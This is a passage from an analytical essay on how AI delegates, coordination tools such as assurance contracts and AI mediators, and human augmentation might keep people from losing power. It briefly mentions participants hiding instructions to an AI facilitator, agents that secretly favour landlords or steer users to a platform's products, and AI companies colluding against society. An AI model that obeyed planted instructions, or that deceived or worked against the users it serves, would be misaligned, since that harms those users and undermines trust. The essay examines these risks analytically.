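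He told Benzell and Fradkin that he hadn't really thought about timelines and meant the essay as a positive vision. He expects that within a couple of years agents will manage calendars well, but he thinks bargaining over noise will take longer because local councils would have to adopt it. He also doesn't want every part of life to become a transaction, since people value being good neighbours too.

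### Bargaining between rich and poor

Money could distort this kind of bargaining even if every agent were perfectly loyal. Rich people might buy better agents, and they could outbid others even if everyone had the same agent.

Krier has several answers to the concern that some people will have better agents than others. Legal work that costs $10,000 today might cost pennies, and governments or charities could provide a basic agent for those who can't pay, much as courts provide public defenders. Governments could also issue agent vouchers, modelled on Sweden's school vouchers, for important matters such as health care and voting. But someone would have to decide what counts as important, and Krier wants to avoid that sort of central planning, so he also suggests giving everyone a basic allowance of computing power to use as they like.

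He adds that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. The comparison is weak because phones don't compete with each other. In the negotiation over the flat, every pound the landlord's agent wins comes from the tenant, so her agent could be excellent by today's standards and still lose to a better one. Krier acknowledges that people with stronger models got better deals in one test at Anthropic, but he suspects the advantage shrinks as models improve.

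Vouchers do nothing about unequal wealth. Krier acknowledges that a poor farmer might sell pollution rights cheaply because he needs cash now. Likewise, forty well-off households might ask 50p each to let a truck through, or £20 in total. Forty poor households might accept 5p each, or £2 in total, because they need the money more, though the parents care no less about their children's lungs. Any truck that can use either street will then take the poor one.

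The best reply is that this already happens, and the residents of the poor street get nothing for it. Krier observes that a polluter is more likely to get away with building in a Brazilian favela than in the Hamptons. Being paid would be better, but residents will be paid only if they own the right to clean air. If the truck operators own the right to drive through, the residents would have to pay them to stay away, and probably couldn't afford to. Who holds these rights at the start may therefore matter more to poor people than how good their agents are.

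Equal votes would avoid the problem for some decisions, but a government would have to reserve those decisions for voting before the richer side could buy them.

### Who would want delegates and who would supply them

Shahidi and colleagues expect people to use AI agents where they already hire human agents, such as in property sales and job searches. A family may buy a house once a decade from a seller whose agent closes deals every week. An AI agent that drew on millions of transactions could remove the family's disadvantage. People would also use agents for things that now take too much effort to be worth attempting.

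Even if each person gains from having an agent, society may not be better off when everyone has one. When applying for a job takes no effort, employers receive so many applications that they struggle to pick the right person. Agents that learn exactly what their users want could also help sellers charge each customer as much as she will pay, unless the agents keep some of that information secret. Shahidi and colleagues regard the overall effect on welfare as an open question.

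Shahidi and colleagues distinguish between a "bring-your-own" agent, which a user takes from site to site, and a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform lends her. The borrowed agent is convenient and may work better on its own platform, but it may steer her towards the platform's preferred products. People might also choose the borrowed agent because of its price. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so Shahidi and colleagues think agents might end up free and funded by advertising, as search engines are. But if agents bargain better with more computing power, their price could rise with the stakes.

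In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue for "agent advocates", delegates that act only for their users, as a lawyer acts for a client. A platform agent belongs to a company with its own interests in the user's choices. For example, an Airbnb guest can sometimes arrange a second stay directly with the owner. If a platform agent handled all her bookings, she might never learn that she could do this, and the company would know her almost as well as a close friend does. Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to win by default because platforms already have the users, data and money.

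Krier is more optimistic about competition. He thinks users will quickly abandon agents that exploit them, because switching will take almost no effort. Kapoor and colleagues expect switching to become harder than it is now, since a new agent would lack what the old one had learned over the years. Their view seems more plausible for people who have used an agent for a long time, unless they can take its memory with them.

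Kapoor and colleagues make three demands:

- Public access to computing power and capable models. A company that lets others build delegates on its model can change its mind, and Meta or Google would have little reason to let their models draw revenue away from their platforms. Kapoor and colleagues want democracies to fund public models, along with affordable computing power, because good agents will probably be too large to run on people's own devices for some time.
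- Open standards. Agents would need a common way to communicate and credentials that show what they can do and who answers for them. Independent clearinghouses, similar to those that process card payments, would look for fraud and collusion.
- Market regulation. Regulators could forbid platforms to block users' agents, and require them to let people take their data elsewhere.

Kapoor and colleagues admit that nobody has solved the technical problem of making an agent loyal, and that companies building advocates would feel the same pressure for profit as other companies. They still call advocates a Pareto improvement, a change that helps someone and makes nobody worse off. That can't be quite right, because platforms would lose revenue and control, which is why the paper expects them to resist.

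ARIA is working on part of the second demand. Its *Scaling Trust* programme has nearly £50 million to help agents deal with each other securely and directly, without a shared platform that sees everything and sets the fees. In one exploratory project, Marro's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* studied contracts between AI agents that don't trust each other. ARIA says a public testing ground should open in early 2027.

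The programme deliberately leaves industry to make agents capable and faithful to their users. But a secure channel protects a deal only from outsiders. Encryption would not protect a tenant whose agent secretly favours landlords who advertise with the agent's maker.

### Why Greenblatt ranks delegates so highly

Greenblatt argues mainly that people still have power and that good advice would help them keep it. With that advice, they could invest as well as anyone else and notice early when shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of a government.

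If capital in the economy grows by 8% a year and a woman's savings grow by 3%, her share of the total falls to 39% of its starting value after 20 years, since (1.03/1.08)^20 ≈ 0.39. If an AI agent invests her savings as well as other people's agents invest theirs, her share stays the same.

Greenblatt prefers AI delegates to measures that keep people economically useful. The Intelligence Curse, an essay series on the same danger, proposes spreading decentralised technology that raises people's economic relevance. Greenblatt answers that companies already have huge incentives to make people with AI more productive, and that extra effort might speed up AI progress without giving people much more time. He also ranks brain-computer interfaces below delegates.

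Greenblatt lists only one measure above delegates, and it would make them easier to build. AI companies would have to let outside firms retrain their models deeply enough to change whom the models serve. Those firms could then compete to offer the most loyal version, while the AI companies kept earning money from the underlying model. Kapoor and colleagues rely on openly published models instead. Greenblatt thinks forcing companies to publish their most capable models would be difficult and dangerous, because anyone could use them, including people who want to make biological weapons.

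People with AI delegates also wouldn't need to solve the whole problem of disempowerment in advance. Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, restates Greenblatt's argument that agents aligned to particular people would at some point start working on the problem for them.

Greenblatt spent only about an hour and a half on the post. He doubts that all humans would be disempowered this way, though he finds it plausible that a small group could end up with most of the power. Commenters questioned whether delegates would come in time. One argued that until AI is good enough to replace most people, skill and money still determine who uses it best, so companies with large legal departments will win. By the time an agent can make up for its owner's lack of skill, the owner's work may already be worthless. Another replied that the powerful are not a single group and that some would oppose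 others.

The first commenter's objection is strong where delegates have to outwit opponents, as in a lawsuit. It is weaker for investing, where an ordinary saver can do about as well as the market by buying a broad index fund. But that helps only people with savings. The same commenter asked what an agent could do for a labourer who is outclassed by robots and has nothing to bargain with. She would still have a vote, and her agent could tell her how to use it, but one vote rarely changes anything unless many other people vote the same way.

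## The case for tools that help groups bargain and act together

A landlord can easily replace one tenant who refuses a rent increase, but would struggle to replace forty who refuse together. If people are weak mainly because they cannot organise, building coordination tools matters more than giving each person a better negotiator. These tools are software that helps several parties find, agree on or keep to a joint course of action. The research organisation Forethought describes several in *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), a series on how near-term AI could help people reason and coordinate.

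### Why large groups fail to act

In the eighteenth century, David Hume observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, since each knows that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. He thought a thousand neighbours couldn't, because each would look for an excuse to leave the work to the others. Mancur Olson built a theory of politics on this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, he argued that it gets worse as groups grow, so in a democracy close-knit minorities tend to prevail over loosely connected majorities. Three landlords, for example, can coordinate on rents more easily than their tenants can, because most of the tenants have never met.

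In a collective action problem, everyone would gain if everyone acted, but each person does better by not acting. Suppose a landlord has 1,000 tenants, and joining a campaign against him costs each tenant $50, perhaps for a lawyer. If at least 400 join, the campaign wins $200 for every tenant, including those who didn't join. With exactly 400 members, the tenants together spend $20,000 and gain $200,000, but a tenant who joins alone loses her $50.

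A conditional pledge, which economists call an assurance contract, removes that risk. She promises $50 but pays only if 400 people sign. The table shows how much she gains or loses in each case.

| Other tenants who join or sign | She joins without a pledge | She signs a pledge | She stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 399 | −$50 | $0 | $0 |
| Exactly 399 | $150 | $150 | $0 |
| 400 or more | $150 | $150 | $200 |

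Tabarrok explained in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (1998) that people stay out both because they fear wasting their effort on a lost cause and because they hope to benefit from other people's effort. The pledge removes the fear, but if 400 others sign, the tenant is still $50 better off not signing.

How much this matters depends on the chance that her signature decides the result. If she thinks each of the other 999 tenants has a 40% chance of signing, the probability that exactly 399 sign is only about 2.6%. On average, signing gains her about $4 (2.6% of $150) and costs her about $25, because there is a roughly even chance that at least 400 others will sign anyway. A purely selfish tenant would not sign. If the others reason the same way, the pledge fails, although nobody loses any money.

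Most people are not purely selfish. Tabarrok imagines a group in which everyone is willing to do their share but nobody knows that the others are too. They may all stay at home without a pledge, but they could all safely sign one. Pledges should therefore work best among people who would gladly do their share but don't trust the others to do theirs.

Organisers need to offer everyone else a further incentive. Olson's answer was to give members a benefit that non-members don't get, such as the discounted insurance that some unions offer. If the discount is worth more than $50, a tenant gains by joining no matter what the others do. Organisers could also go ahead only if all 1,000 tenants sign, which makes free riding impossible but lets a single tenant block the campaign.

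Tabarrok proposed a cleverer version, the dominant assurance contract, in which a sponsor pays every signer a bonus if the pledge fails, so even someone who expects failure has a reason to sign. The bonuses can be expensive, though. The selfish tenant above would want about $45, so a campaign that ended one signature short would cost its sponsor almost $18,000. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) reports an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which these contracts increased the provision of public goods. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* is more pessimistic about the sums they can raise, because organisers rarely know who values a project highly enough. It suggests that advanced AI might be better at predicting this.

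Ordinary conditional pledges are already common in crowdfunding. According to *Alex Tabarrok's Forthcoming or Published Papers*, millions of campaigns have raised billions of dollars for local public goods, but most campaigns fail. Tabarrok attributes the failures to the weakness of the standard contract. A pledge needs only a form and a counter, so a lack of AI has not held pledges back.

### When joining is dangerous

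Tenants may risk more than $50 by joining a tenants' group. In The New Republic's *My Life on Rent Strike*, an organiser in Philadelphia recalls going door to door early in the pandemic to talk to tenants of New Age Realty Group, which managed over 900 units. Some hesitated for fear that landlords would blacklist them, and some wouldn't open the door. The tenants' group still grew to about 100 members.

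A refund doesn't help a tenant whose landlord has already seen her name on a pledge. Cashman (2026) proposes a pledge that also hides the signatures in *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts*. For example, employees might sign a letter asking their firm to change a policy, knowing that nobody can see who has signed until 200 people have, when all the names are released together. If fewer than 200 sign, the administrator destroys the letter.

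Cashman shows why secrecy can produce a larger group than open organising. One employee has already criticised her employer in a public letter. A second will sign if the letter would then have at least two names, a third needs at least three, and two more each need at least five. The second and third sign in turn, but the letter then stalls because the next signer would be only the fourth. If the last two sign in secret, both names can be added at once, taking the letter from three names to five.

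Simpler methods don't solve this. The last two could agree to sign at noon, but one might back out and leave the other exposed. An anonymous poll could show that most employees support the letter, but everyone may know that already and still not want to be the next to sign. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026) also notes that a survey measures hidden support but doesn't let people reveal their names only if enough others join.

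The method assumes that extra signatures never make existing signers less safe, which seems reasonable for most workplace letters. A leak is a more practical danger, because someone has to hold the list, and the people on it wouldn't have signed in public. Cashman suggests that cryptography could remove the need to trust any one person with the list. The argument rests on a mathematical model, so it shows that such letters could work but not how many people would sign one.

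### From strangers to a bargain

Pledges work once people know each other and agree on a demand. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes AI tools that could help people get to that point, along with tools for monitoring deals and overseeing institutions.

"Background networking" would help the tenants find each other. Each person lets an assistant read data such as her social media posts and chatbot history. The assistant builds a private profile of what she wants, asks her about anything unclear and searches a shared registry for people with matching aims. It reveals only what both sides need to decide whether to get in touch. Fifty tenants who had each complained to a chatbot about the same broken boiler might find each other within a day.

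Forethought thinks current systems could already do this, though large-scale use would need a registry. The main obstacle is privacy. A government could search a registry of people's wishes to find dissidents, but if no outsider can look inside, criminals can use it to find accomplices. Forethought is unsure how best to handle this. People are also reluctant to pay to find a group that doesn't exist yet, so Forethought suggests that entrepreneurs or philanthropists could put up the money, perhaps with something like Tabarrok's bonus.

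The tenants would then have to decide what to ask for. In "fast facilitation", an AI system reads the background and briefly interviews each participant in private. It identifies where they agree and disagree, researches disputed points and drafts a proposal, then revises the draft in response to complaints until it has broad support. Fast facilitation is designed for groups of 3 to 300, so 1,000 tenants might have to begin with a separate group for each building.

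Forethought lists this tool first among its sketches, which run roughly from most to least achievable. Language models are good at gathering and summarizing many views, and the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from 2024, already did a version of this. It is less clear whether language models can accurately map an ongoing argument. The tool also has to be better than existing ways of reaching agreement and resist participants who lie or hide instructions to the AI in their answers. Forethought thinks openness may be enough protection, since other members could look for abuse.

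In the talks with the landlord, each side would have a delegate, with a neutral AI mediator between them. The mediator would hear both sides' private information without passing it on. The tenants may be willing to pay 4% more if repairs happen within a week, and the landlord may be willing to promise this in return for two-year leases, but neither wants to admit it first. The mediator would then search for deals both sides would like and propose them to the delegates, who would consult the tenants and the landlord.

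People can already try this on small matters, and Forethought suggests starting with the office thermostat. It says that for high-stakes matters, today's security is inadequate and the problem of keeping delegates loyal is unsolved. Bargaining theory also implies that one side will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator.

To make the mediator more secure, *LLMs as trusted mediators* proposes running it in a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that isolates a program even from the computer's owner and proves which code is running. The tenants could then check that the landlord hadn't tampered with the mediator, but they still wouldn't know whether the untampered version was fair.

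A deal is worth little to tenants who can't afford to enforce it, so Forethought also wants cheap arbitration. Both sides agree in the contract to use an AI adjudicator and confirm that it interprets the terms correctly. In a dispute, the adjudicator collects records, interviews the parties, considers the case from several viewpoints and explains its decision. It might then release money from escrow. Either side can pay a small fee for a deeper automated review, or a larger one to involve human auditors, and can ultimately go to court.

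Language models can do basic versions of every step up to the explained decision. They are poor at weighing conflicting evidence about physical events, such as whether the plumber never came or the tenant wouldn't let him in. Forethought also expects people to need a lot of convincing that an adjudicator is neutral before they accept its rulings on anything important. The rulings will be useful only if courts enforce them or the contract is self-enforcing.

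Finally, a tenants' union needs rules about who can call a rent strike or accept an offer. "Charter tech" would read a proposed set of rules, model who gains power under them, predict how people will behave and suggest safer wording. It might flag, for example, that a committee with the power to expel members could expel its opponents just before an election. The simplest version is a language model that checks the text for known problems, and more complex versions would simulate members with different goals. Forethought suggests testing the predictions on open-source projects and other communities that often change their rules. Forethought's main worry is that attackers could use the software to find the same loopholes, so it wants everyone to have access.

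### What organisers use now

Tenants' groups are growing with much simpler tools. In *Building Tenant Power*, an interview on Action Network's blog, the organising director of the North Carolina Tenants Union describes adapting Action Builder, a tool Action Network makes, for use across the state. The union tracks flats as well as people, which makes sense because when a tenant moves out, there is still a neighbour to recruit.

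Philadelphia has gone from about five known tenant unions to more than 20 since the pandemic, according to WHYY's *Philly tenant unions have quadrupled since the pandemic*. Organisers helped shape two laws that advocates expect to reduce retaliation by landlords. At the start of the pandemic, tenants of New Age Realty Group had feared blacklisting. After organising for a couple of months, about two dozen of the company's tenants at Florence Gardens took a petition to its office, where the property manager gave them his card and told them to arrange a meeting.

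KNKX's *‘Stronger together’* (2026) reports that renters in six buildings in Tacoma, Washington, voted to unionise within about six months. Their demands include a two-year rent freeze and faster repairs. Their landlords have refused to meet them, and the tenants are considering a rent strike. An AI facilitator might have helped the tenants reach the vote sooner, but the landlords could still have refused to meet. Tools for organising a strike would do more for these tenants than tools for improving talks with their landlords.

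Landlords are buying AI too. In WHYY's *Philly tenants are fighting to limit AI in property management*, the HOW Group, which runs 25 apartment buildings in Philadelphia, says it uses customised software to remind tenants of late rent and handle repair requests. The company does this to save staff time. Tenant advocates have responded by seeking legal limits on such software, which they say can misrepresent repair requests and leave tenants without an accurate record.

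Forethought expects a similar imbalance in coordination tools. Businesses will pay for faster negotiation because it makes them money, while governments and large public groups have weaker commercial incentives. Running these systems for thousands of people could also be expensive, so by default the tools may mostly help the wealthy. Forethought proposes starting early, building trust by working openly, and aiming some projects at very large groups, which might otherwise get the tools last.

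### Cartels and coup plotters

Forethought warns that the same tools could help companies fix prices, criminals form rings and small groups plot coups. AI companies might collude against the rest of society. People might also become more selfish if automated enforcement replaced the reputations and relationships that now reward decent behaviour.

Forethought wants to speed up only "defence-favoured" coordination technology, meaning projects that take care over possible harms and choose the safer parts of the field. Its examples include facilitation that anyone can inspect and charter software that everyone can use. But Forethought admits it is not yet confident which designs are best, so the label describes an aim more than a test a tool could pass or fail.

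Forethought argues that someone will build these tools anyway, and that they could help the rest of society organise against abuse. Olson's theory also implies that easier coordination should help large groups most, because small groups can already act together fairly easily. For example, three landlords who can already fix rents among themselves gain little from an AI mediator, but their tenants could gain a lot.

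That reasoning is weaker for conspiracies whose members can't trust one another. An officer who wants to overthrow the government takes a huge risk with the first colleague he approaches. Cashman's contract could remove much of that risk in the same way it protects employees from their boss, by letting the officers sign in secret and learn each other's names only once enough had joined.

Tenants can publicise their demand and hide only their names, whereas people plotting a coup must also hide their plan. A service that published every statement it collected signatures for would therefore be of little use for a coup. It could still serve most tenants and employees, though it would also show a dictator that opponents were organising.

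Coordination tools could also fail together if most of them run on the same model, because they would share its faults. A model that slightly favours whoever writes more formally would favour landlords with lawyers in mediation, in arbitration and on appeal. Human judges are biased too, but not all in the same direction. Running several models on each dispute and investigating disagreements would catch some errors, but not those that all the models had learned from similar data.

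A reader commenting on Forethought's sketches asked who would control the system that handles all these agreements, and compared it to financial infrastructure, whose owners shape the market. For example, the 1,000 tenants might rely on one company to find each other, settle their demands and negotiate their rent, and landlords might be that company's biggest customers.

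## The case for raising human capabilities directly

Delegates and coordination tools give people better help without changing the people themselves. Supporters of human augmentation doubt that this will be enough. They argue that if firms and governments keep whoever is most capable, people will stay relevant only by becoming more capable, whether by pairing closely with AI, using implants or genetics, or even moving their minds onto computers.

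Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, is the best-known supporter of raising human capabilities directly. Vance's *The Merge* describes a Silicon Valley belief that human and artificial intelligence will become one, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that a merge was probably the best case. *Labor-Replacing AI Could Lead to Human Disempowerment*, a list of research needs, suggests more modestly that augmentation, from better interfaces to implants, could help keep people economically capable and able to oversee AI.

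### Working closely with AI

The quickest way to raise a person's capabilities without surgery is for her to work with AI all day until delegating to it and correcting it become habits. The tools already exist and improve every few months, but her employer can also use them without her. Even if AI makes her better at her job, the firm will keep her only if what she adds to the AI's work is worth more than her pay.

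Chess players have been testing how well people play with help from computers since the 1990s. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, promoted "advanced chess", in which both players consult a computer, after IBM's Deep Blue beat him in 1997. In 1998 he drew such a match 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. The computers caught both players' tactical mistakes, removing one of Kasparov's main advantages. In 2005, two American amateurs using three computers won an online tournament that allowed any mix of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer playing alone.

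That was probably true in 2005, but chess programs kept improving. By the late 2010s, a player who overruled the best programs usually chose a worse move. Correspondence players can still spend days consulting programs about a single move, but nearly all their top games end in draws, so it is hard to tell from the results whether the humans contribute anything. People were useful partners for perhaps 10 to 20 years after a machine first beat the world champion. Professional chess survives because audiences want to watch people play. Similar preferences may protect some other jobs, but probably not contract review.

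### Experiments with human-AI teams

Chess is only one game. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, most of them on AI that predates modern chatbots. On average, teams did better than people alone but worse than whichever partner was better alone. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks, with very different results:

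| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Change from adding the person to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | −4 points |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | +17 points |

People judging the hotel reviews could have scored 73% by accepting every answer the AI gave. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at telling when it is wrong. Across the experiments, people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by about half a standard deviation.

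These experiments are now old, and results were already changing in 2024. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022–23 showed no overall gain or loss. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), published by the same team in October 2026, still finds a loss compared with the better partner working alone. Across 420 papers on generative AI, human-AI teams beat people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell short of the better partner by 0.35. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team would beat about 70% of unaided people but only about 36% of the results that the better partner gets alone.

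The second comparison differs slightly from the one that matters for jobs, because the better partner is sometimes the human. A hospital whose doctors outperform the AI still needs its doctors, even if the AI's advice makes them a little worse. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. AI agents did most of the reviewing, with small human checks. Because peer review takes time, many of the experiments must have used models that are now outdated.

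Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the finding is correlational. Dividing the work this way is the most promising arrangement for people, since each side can do what it is better at. It will keep a person involved for as long as she does some part better than the AI.

### Brain implants

A brain-computer interface turns brain activity into commands. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes one that lets paralysed people type by trying to move their fingers. Electrodes pick up each attempt, software works out which letter it stands for, and a language model then tidies the text. The academic consortium BrainGate ran the trial, in which both participants used the device at home. The faster participant reached 22 words a minute with 1.6% of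 words wrong.

BrainGate has also worked on speech. Casey Harrell, who lost his voice to the motor neurone disease ALS, can now talk through an implant for twelve hours at a stretch, according to Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026).

Neuralink's trials had 21 participants in January 2026 and are open in four countries. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) collects the company's own figures. Some participants typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Several controlled a cursor at 8 to 10 bits a second, about as fast as an able-bodied person with a mouse, and one exceeded 10 in his first week. Neuralink reports no serious side effects from its implant. No regulator has approved the implant for sale. The company hopes to reach 140 words a minute in a speech trial, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to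 Neuroscience* (2026).

Paradromics, another American company, completed its first long-term implantation in June (Paradromics, 2026). The participant now sends texts and makes phone calls with a synthesised voice. The device has more than 400 electrodes and picks up speech she only attempts or imagines (News India Times, *She lost her voice*).

Synchron avoids open brain surgery by threading a mesh tube through the jugular vein to a vessel over the brain's movement area. Ten volunteers received the first version of the implant. In November 2026 the company confirmed that it had paused trials of the second version because of a problem with the cable that carries the signals, according to Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026). Synchron says the fault poses no safety problem.

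All these trials enrol people with severe disabilities, and companies still need larger trials before they can sell an implant in the United States. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) found small, sometimes overlapping groups of patients and incomplete long-term follow-up, and it does not call any of the designs generally safe. Implants may become a treatment within several years, but healthy workers would probably have to wait much longer. Nobody has yet shown that an implant would make them better at their jobs.

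### Whether a faster connection would help

Musk's case for giving implants to healthy people is about bandwidth, the amount of information a connection carries each second. "You just can't communicate through your fingers," he said in 2018. He thinks people have far more going on in their heads than they can express by typing, so they are too slow to work with AI as equals.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reply that thought itself is slow. They estimate that people perceive, decide and act at about 10 bits a second, although their senses take in roughly a billion. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

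The estimate for typing is simple. An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, or two a second. At five characters a word, that makes ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of new information, so:

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Finger speed may limit how fast people type, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second. A champion who memorised a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second.

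The typing formula also gives a rough rate for implants. Zheng and Meister report that earlier devices reached 90 characters a minute for imagined handwriting and 62 words a minute for speech.

| Method | Words per minute | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Handwriting implant | 18 | 1.5 |
| BrainGate typing, 2026 | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink typing, best reported | 40 | 3.3 |
| Earlier speech implant | 62 | 5.2 |
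| Advanced typist | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink's target for speech | 140 | 12 |
| Comfortable narration aloud | 160 | 13 |

Neuralink's target speed would greatly help someone who can't speak, but a healthy person can already talk that fast. Even the BrainGate participant who typed 22 words a minute could still speak, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

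The figure of 10 bits a second is only a rough average. Zheng and Meister's own table puts reading at 28 to 45 and recognising objects at 30 to 50. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said unconscious processes such as walking could run much faster. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, adds that nobody has measured how fast a hidden stream of plans or meanings might run in the brain. More electrodes could still reduce errors and make an implant quicker to use, but Jiang expects the gains to shrink once the limit is how fast a person forms her next intention.

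Matt Angle of Paradromics accepts that decisions are slow, but in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* he defends fast implants because people care about experience as well as decisions. For example, nobody who can see would swap sight for a spoken description of the room. That is a good reason to build better implants for blind and paralysed people, but it does little to support Musk's argument, because employers pay for workers' judgement, not for how vivid their experience is.

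People may be limited more by how fast they can understand information than by how fast they can produce it. Anthropic's employees already have trouble reading everything their agents write, and an implant that let them give instructions faster would only give them more to read. To help them, it would have to speed up their understanding. Jiang thinks brain stimulation might speed up learning, but doubts that it could install a skill such as playing the piano, which depends on the player's own hands, hearing and years of correcting mistakes.

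### Genetic selection and editing

Parents who use IVF can already choose among embryos using genetic scores, which add up the small effects of many genes. Some American companies offer scores for intelligence. Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add about 2.5 IQ points compared with choosing an average one.

Better genetic scores for choosing embryos would help, but not enormously. Suppose a score explained 10% of the variance in IQ. The variance in predicted IQ among embryos with the same parents is about half that among unrelated people, so its standard deviation would be 15 × √(0.10/2), or about 3.4 points. The highest-scoring of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of roughly 5 points. Many couples have fewer than ten usable embryos, and not every embryo leads to a birth, so the gain would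 often be smaller.

Editing embryos could in principle raise intelligence further by changing many genes at once. But thousands of genetic variants influence intelligence, mostly by tiny amounts. An editing mistake would also affect the child for life and could pass to later generations. He Jiankui, who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, had tried to change a single gene to protect them from HIV. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. Many countries ban creating babies from edited embryos.

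Either way, the benefits take a generation to arrive. A child born in 2027 will turn 18 in 2045.

### Brain emulation

The most radical proposal is to scan a brain in enough detail to run it as software. Emulation is the only one of these routes that could let a human mind run at a computer's pace. An emulated lawyer could escape the 10-bit limit by working faster on faster hardware and making copies of herself.

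Brain emulation is also the furthest away. Researchers published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, and a full map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000, in 2024. A model based on the fly map correctly predicted which neurons help to control feeding and grooming, but it is far from a working copy of a fly. A human brain has some 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many as a fruit fly's. A wiring map also leaves out much of what an emulation would need, such as how strongly each connection acts and how it changes with learning.

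Even success might not help ordinary people. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagined cheap copies of the most productive minds taking nearly all the jobs. Everyone else would live on investments, if they had any.

### Keeping up with AI

AI systems improve within months, while genes don't improve after birth and a new implant means another operation. Each release improves the tools of someone who works closely with AI, but it also improves the AI that could work without her. If a new model classified 95% of the bird images correctly, the person who scores 81% alone would have to help it exceed 95% to add anything, with eyesight no better than before.

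Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants an international halt to advanced AI development, has proposed using the time to make people more intelligent. Even genetic selection could matter if the halt were long enough. Otherwise, the strongest argument for biological augmentation may be that it would improve oversight. More capable people might catch dangerous mistakes that others would miss, which could be very valuable even if they did little of the ordinary work.

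### An augmented upper class

Augmentation might keep some people relevant and leave everyone else behind. If fifty augmented lawyers could do the work of a thousand, their firm would still need humans, but the other 950 would have no more leverage than if AI had replaced them. Genetic advantages could also pass to children, as wealth does. Francis Fukuyama warned in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that changing human nature could undermine the idea that people are equal.

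The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued in *Beyond Humanity?* (2011) that governments would have reason to spread enhancements that make people more productive, much as they spread literacy and vaccination. That is plausible while a state needs productive citizens. If AI can do their work, the state loses much of its reason to pay for their enhancements, so public funding would have to start before then.

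AI software is likely to spread most widely, because copying it costs little. Implants need surgeons and years of follow-up. They could also become hard to refuse, because if they made rivals' employees better at their jobs, a firm might require its own staff to get them, just as competition pushed the hammer maker into buying robots.

### Whether the person still decides

When most of someone's added ability comes from AI, it may be unclear whose decisions she is carrying out. An implant that reads more of the brain also picks up words she considered and rejected. Jiang argues that a decoded thought counts as her expression only if she selects, recognises and authorises it. Those steps take time, so a company that wants a faster device will be tempted to rely more on software's guesses and have her confirm fewer of them. Angle, whose company is developing an alternative to AI copilots, warns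 that people lose agency when a copilot takes over most of their movements.

By Zheng and Meister's measure, a 1,000-word contract contains about 5,000 bits. If an AI drafts it and a lawyer only clicks "approve" or "reject", she supplies at most one bit. Her choice can still matter, because refusing to sign may be the most important decision in the deal. But she needs to understand the contract well enough to know when to refuse, and her refusal has to be binding.

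Someone with an implant would also need to be able to stop using it. Zheng and Meister note that the main companies making retinal implants went out of business and left patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes. A lawyer who couldn't do her job without an implant would have something to offer her firm, but she would have very little bargaining power if the implant's maker raised the subscription price.

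## The case that tools cannot replace lost bargaining power

*Gradual Disempowerment* includes AI delegates among its remedies, but one of its lead authors doubts that they would be enough. In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit (2025) supposes that everyone already has a loyal AI agent. Companies and states would very likely have agents too, since they can pay far more for them. Agents would then strengthen everyone, but people could still lose influence if institutions gained more.

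### When institutions have agents too

As an illustration, Kulveit divides the world's agency into 60% for people, 20% for companies and 20% for states. Suppose AI makes people three times as effective but companies and states ten times as effective. People's share then falls to 31%, since 3 × 60 = 180, 10 × 40 = 400 and 180/580 ≈ 0.31. Their share of control falls by about half even though each person can do three times as much. All these numbers are invented, and people would keep their 60% if AI helped everyone equally.

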